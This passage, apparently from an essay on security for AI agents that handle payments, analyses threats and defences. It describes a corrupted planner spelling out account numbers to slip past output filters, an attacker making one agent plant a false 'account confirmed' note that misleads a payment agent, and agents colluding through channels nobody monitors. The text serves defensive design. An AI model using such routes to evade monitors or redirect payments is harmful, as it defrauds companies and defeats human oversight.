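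Information can also leak through operations that the policy allows. If a transfer fails, the error message may copy the payee's account number into a log that an outside vendor stores. Errico proposes filtering such outputs and applying the session's sensitivity labels to them, but claims only partial protection. Chen excludes hidden side channels. A filter can catch an account number in its usual format but may miss one that a corrupted planner writes out in words or spreads over several payment references.

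Agents can also influence each other through a shared service. Suppose one agent processes invoices, another pays them, and both can edit notes in the supplier database. An attacker who corrupts the invoice agent can make it add the note "new account confirmed by phone" to the print shop's entry. The payment agent may rely on the note and propose a transfer to the attacker. Writing and reading notes are both part of the agents' normal work.

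Errico observes that an agent can't tell whether another agent that gives it a task is compromised. AARM partly addresses this by passing the user's original request along with the task and limiting what the second agent may do. This helps when one agent openly delegates to another, but not when one leaves a note for another in a database, because the note doesn't carry the original request. Agents can also communicate in places that no one planned to monitor, such as the message board used in the Hugging Face intrusion. Full protection would require common standards for tracing tasks across agents and for agents to verify each other's receipts, which Errico describes as unfinished research.

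For payments, it may be easier to limit what the agents can do together than to monitor what they write to each other. In Chen's system, agents that share a budget also share one ledger, and each reservation happens in a single indivisible step, so two agents can't spend the same remaining money even if they collude. Rhodes and Kang don't yet have rules for two contracts that use the same resource at the same time. A shared budget would do less to protect the supplier directory, because a single leaked copy is enough to do the damage.

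### Engineering problems and questions of judgment

More engineering could bring some of these threats inside the models. Others depend on judging what the user or the company wanted, and several involve both:

| Threat | What engineering could add | What still requires judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised gateway or recorder | Voting, attested hardware, outside witnesses | Very little |
| Effects outside the boundary | A fuller list of routes, blocked connections, shared budgets | Whether an exchange between agents is part of the task |
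| Wrong trusted information | Tests of tool labels, signed descriptions | How much authority a user meant to give to outside text |
| Harmful series of allowed steps | Running totals, labels on sensitive data | Whether an unusual series of steps serves the request |
| Fraud within the limits | Lower limits, checks against supplier records | Whether the company wanted this purchase |
| Contract that permits harm | Hard limits, quick revocation | Whether the contract says what the company meant |

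The last two are the hardest to include in a model, because the answer may not exist when the gateway has to decide. A clerk who tells the agent to pay all open invoices may never have thought about toner. In that case, analyzing the clerk's words can't reveal whether the company wants to pay for it, so someone has to ask.
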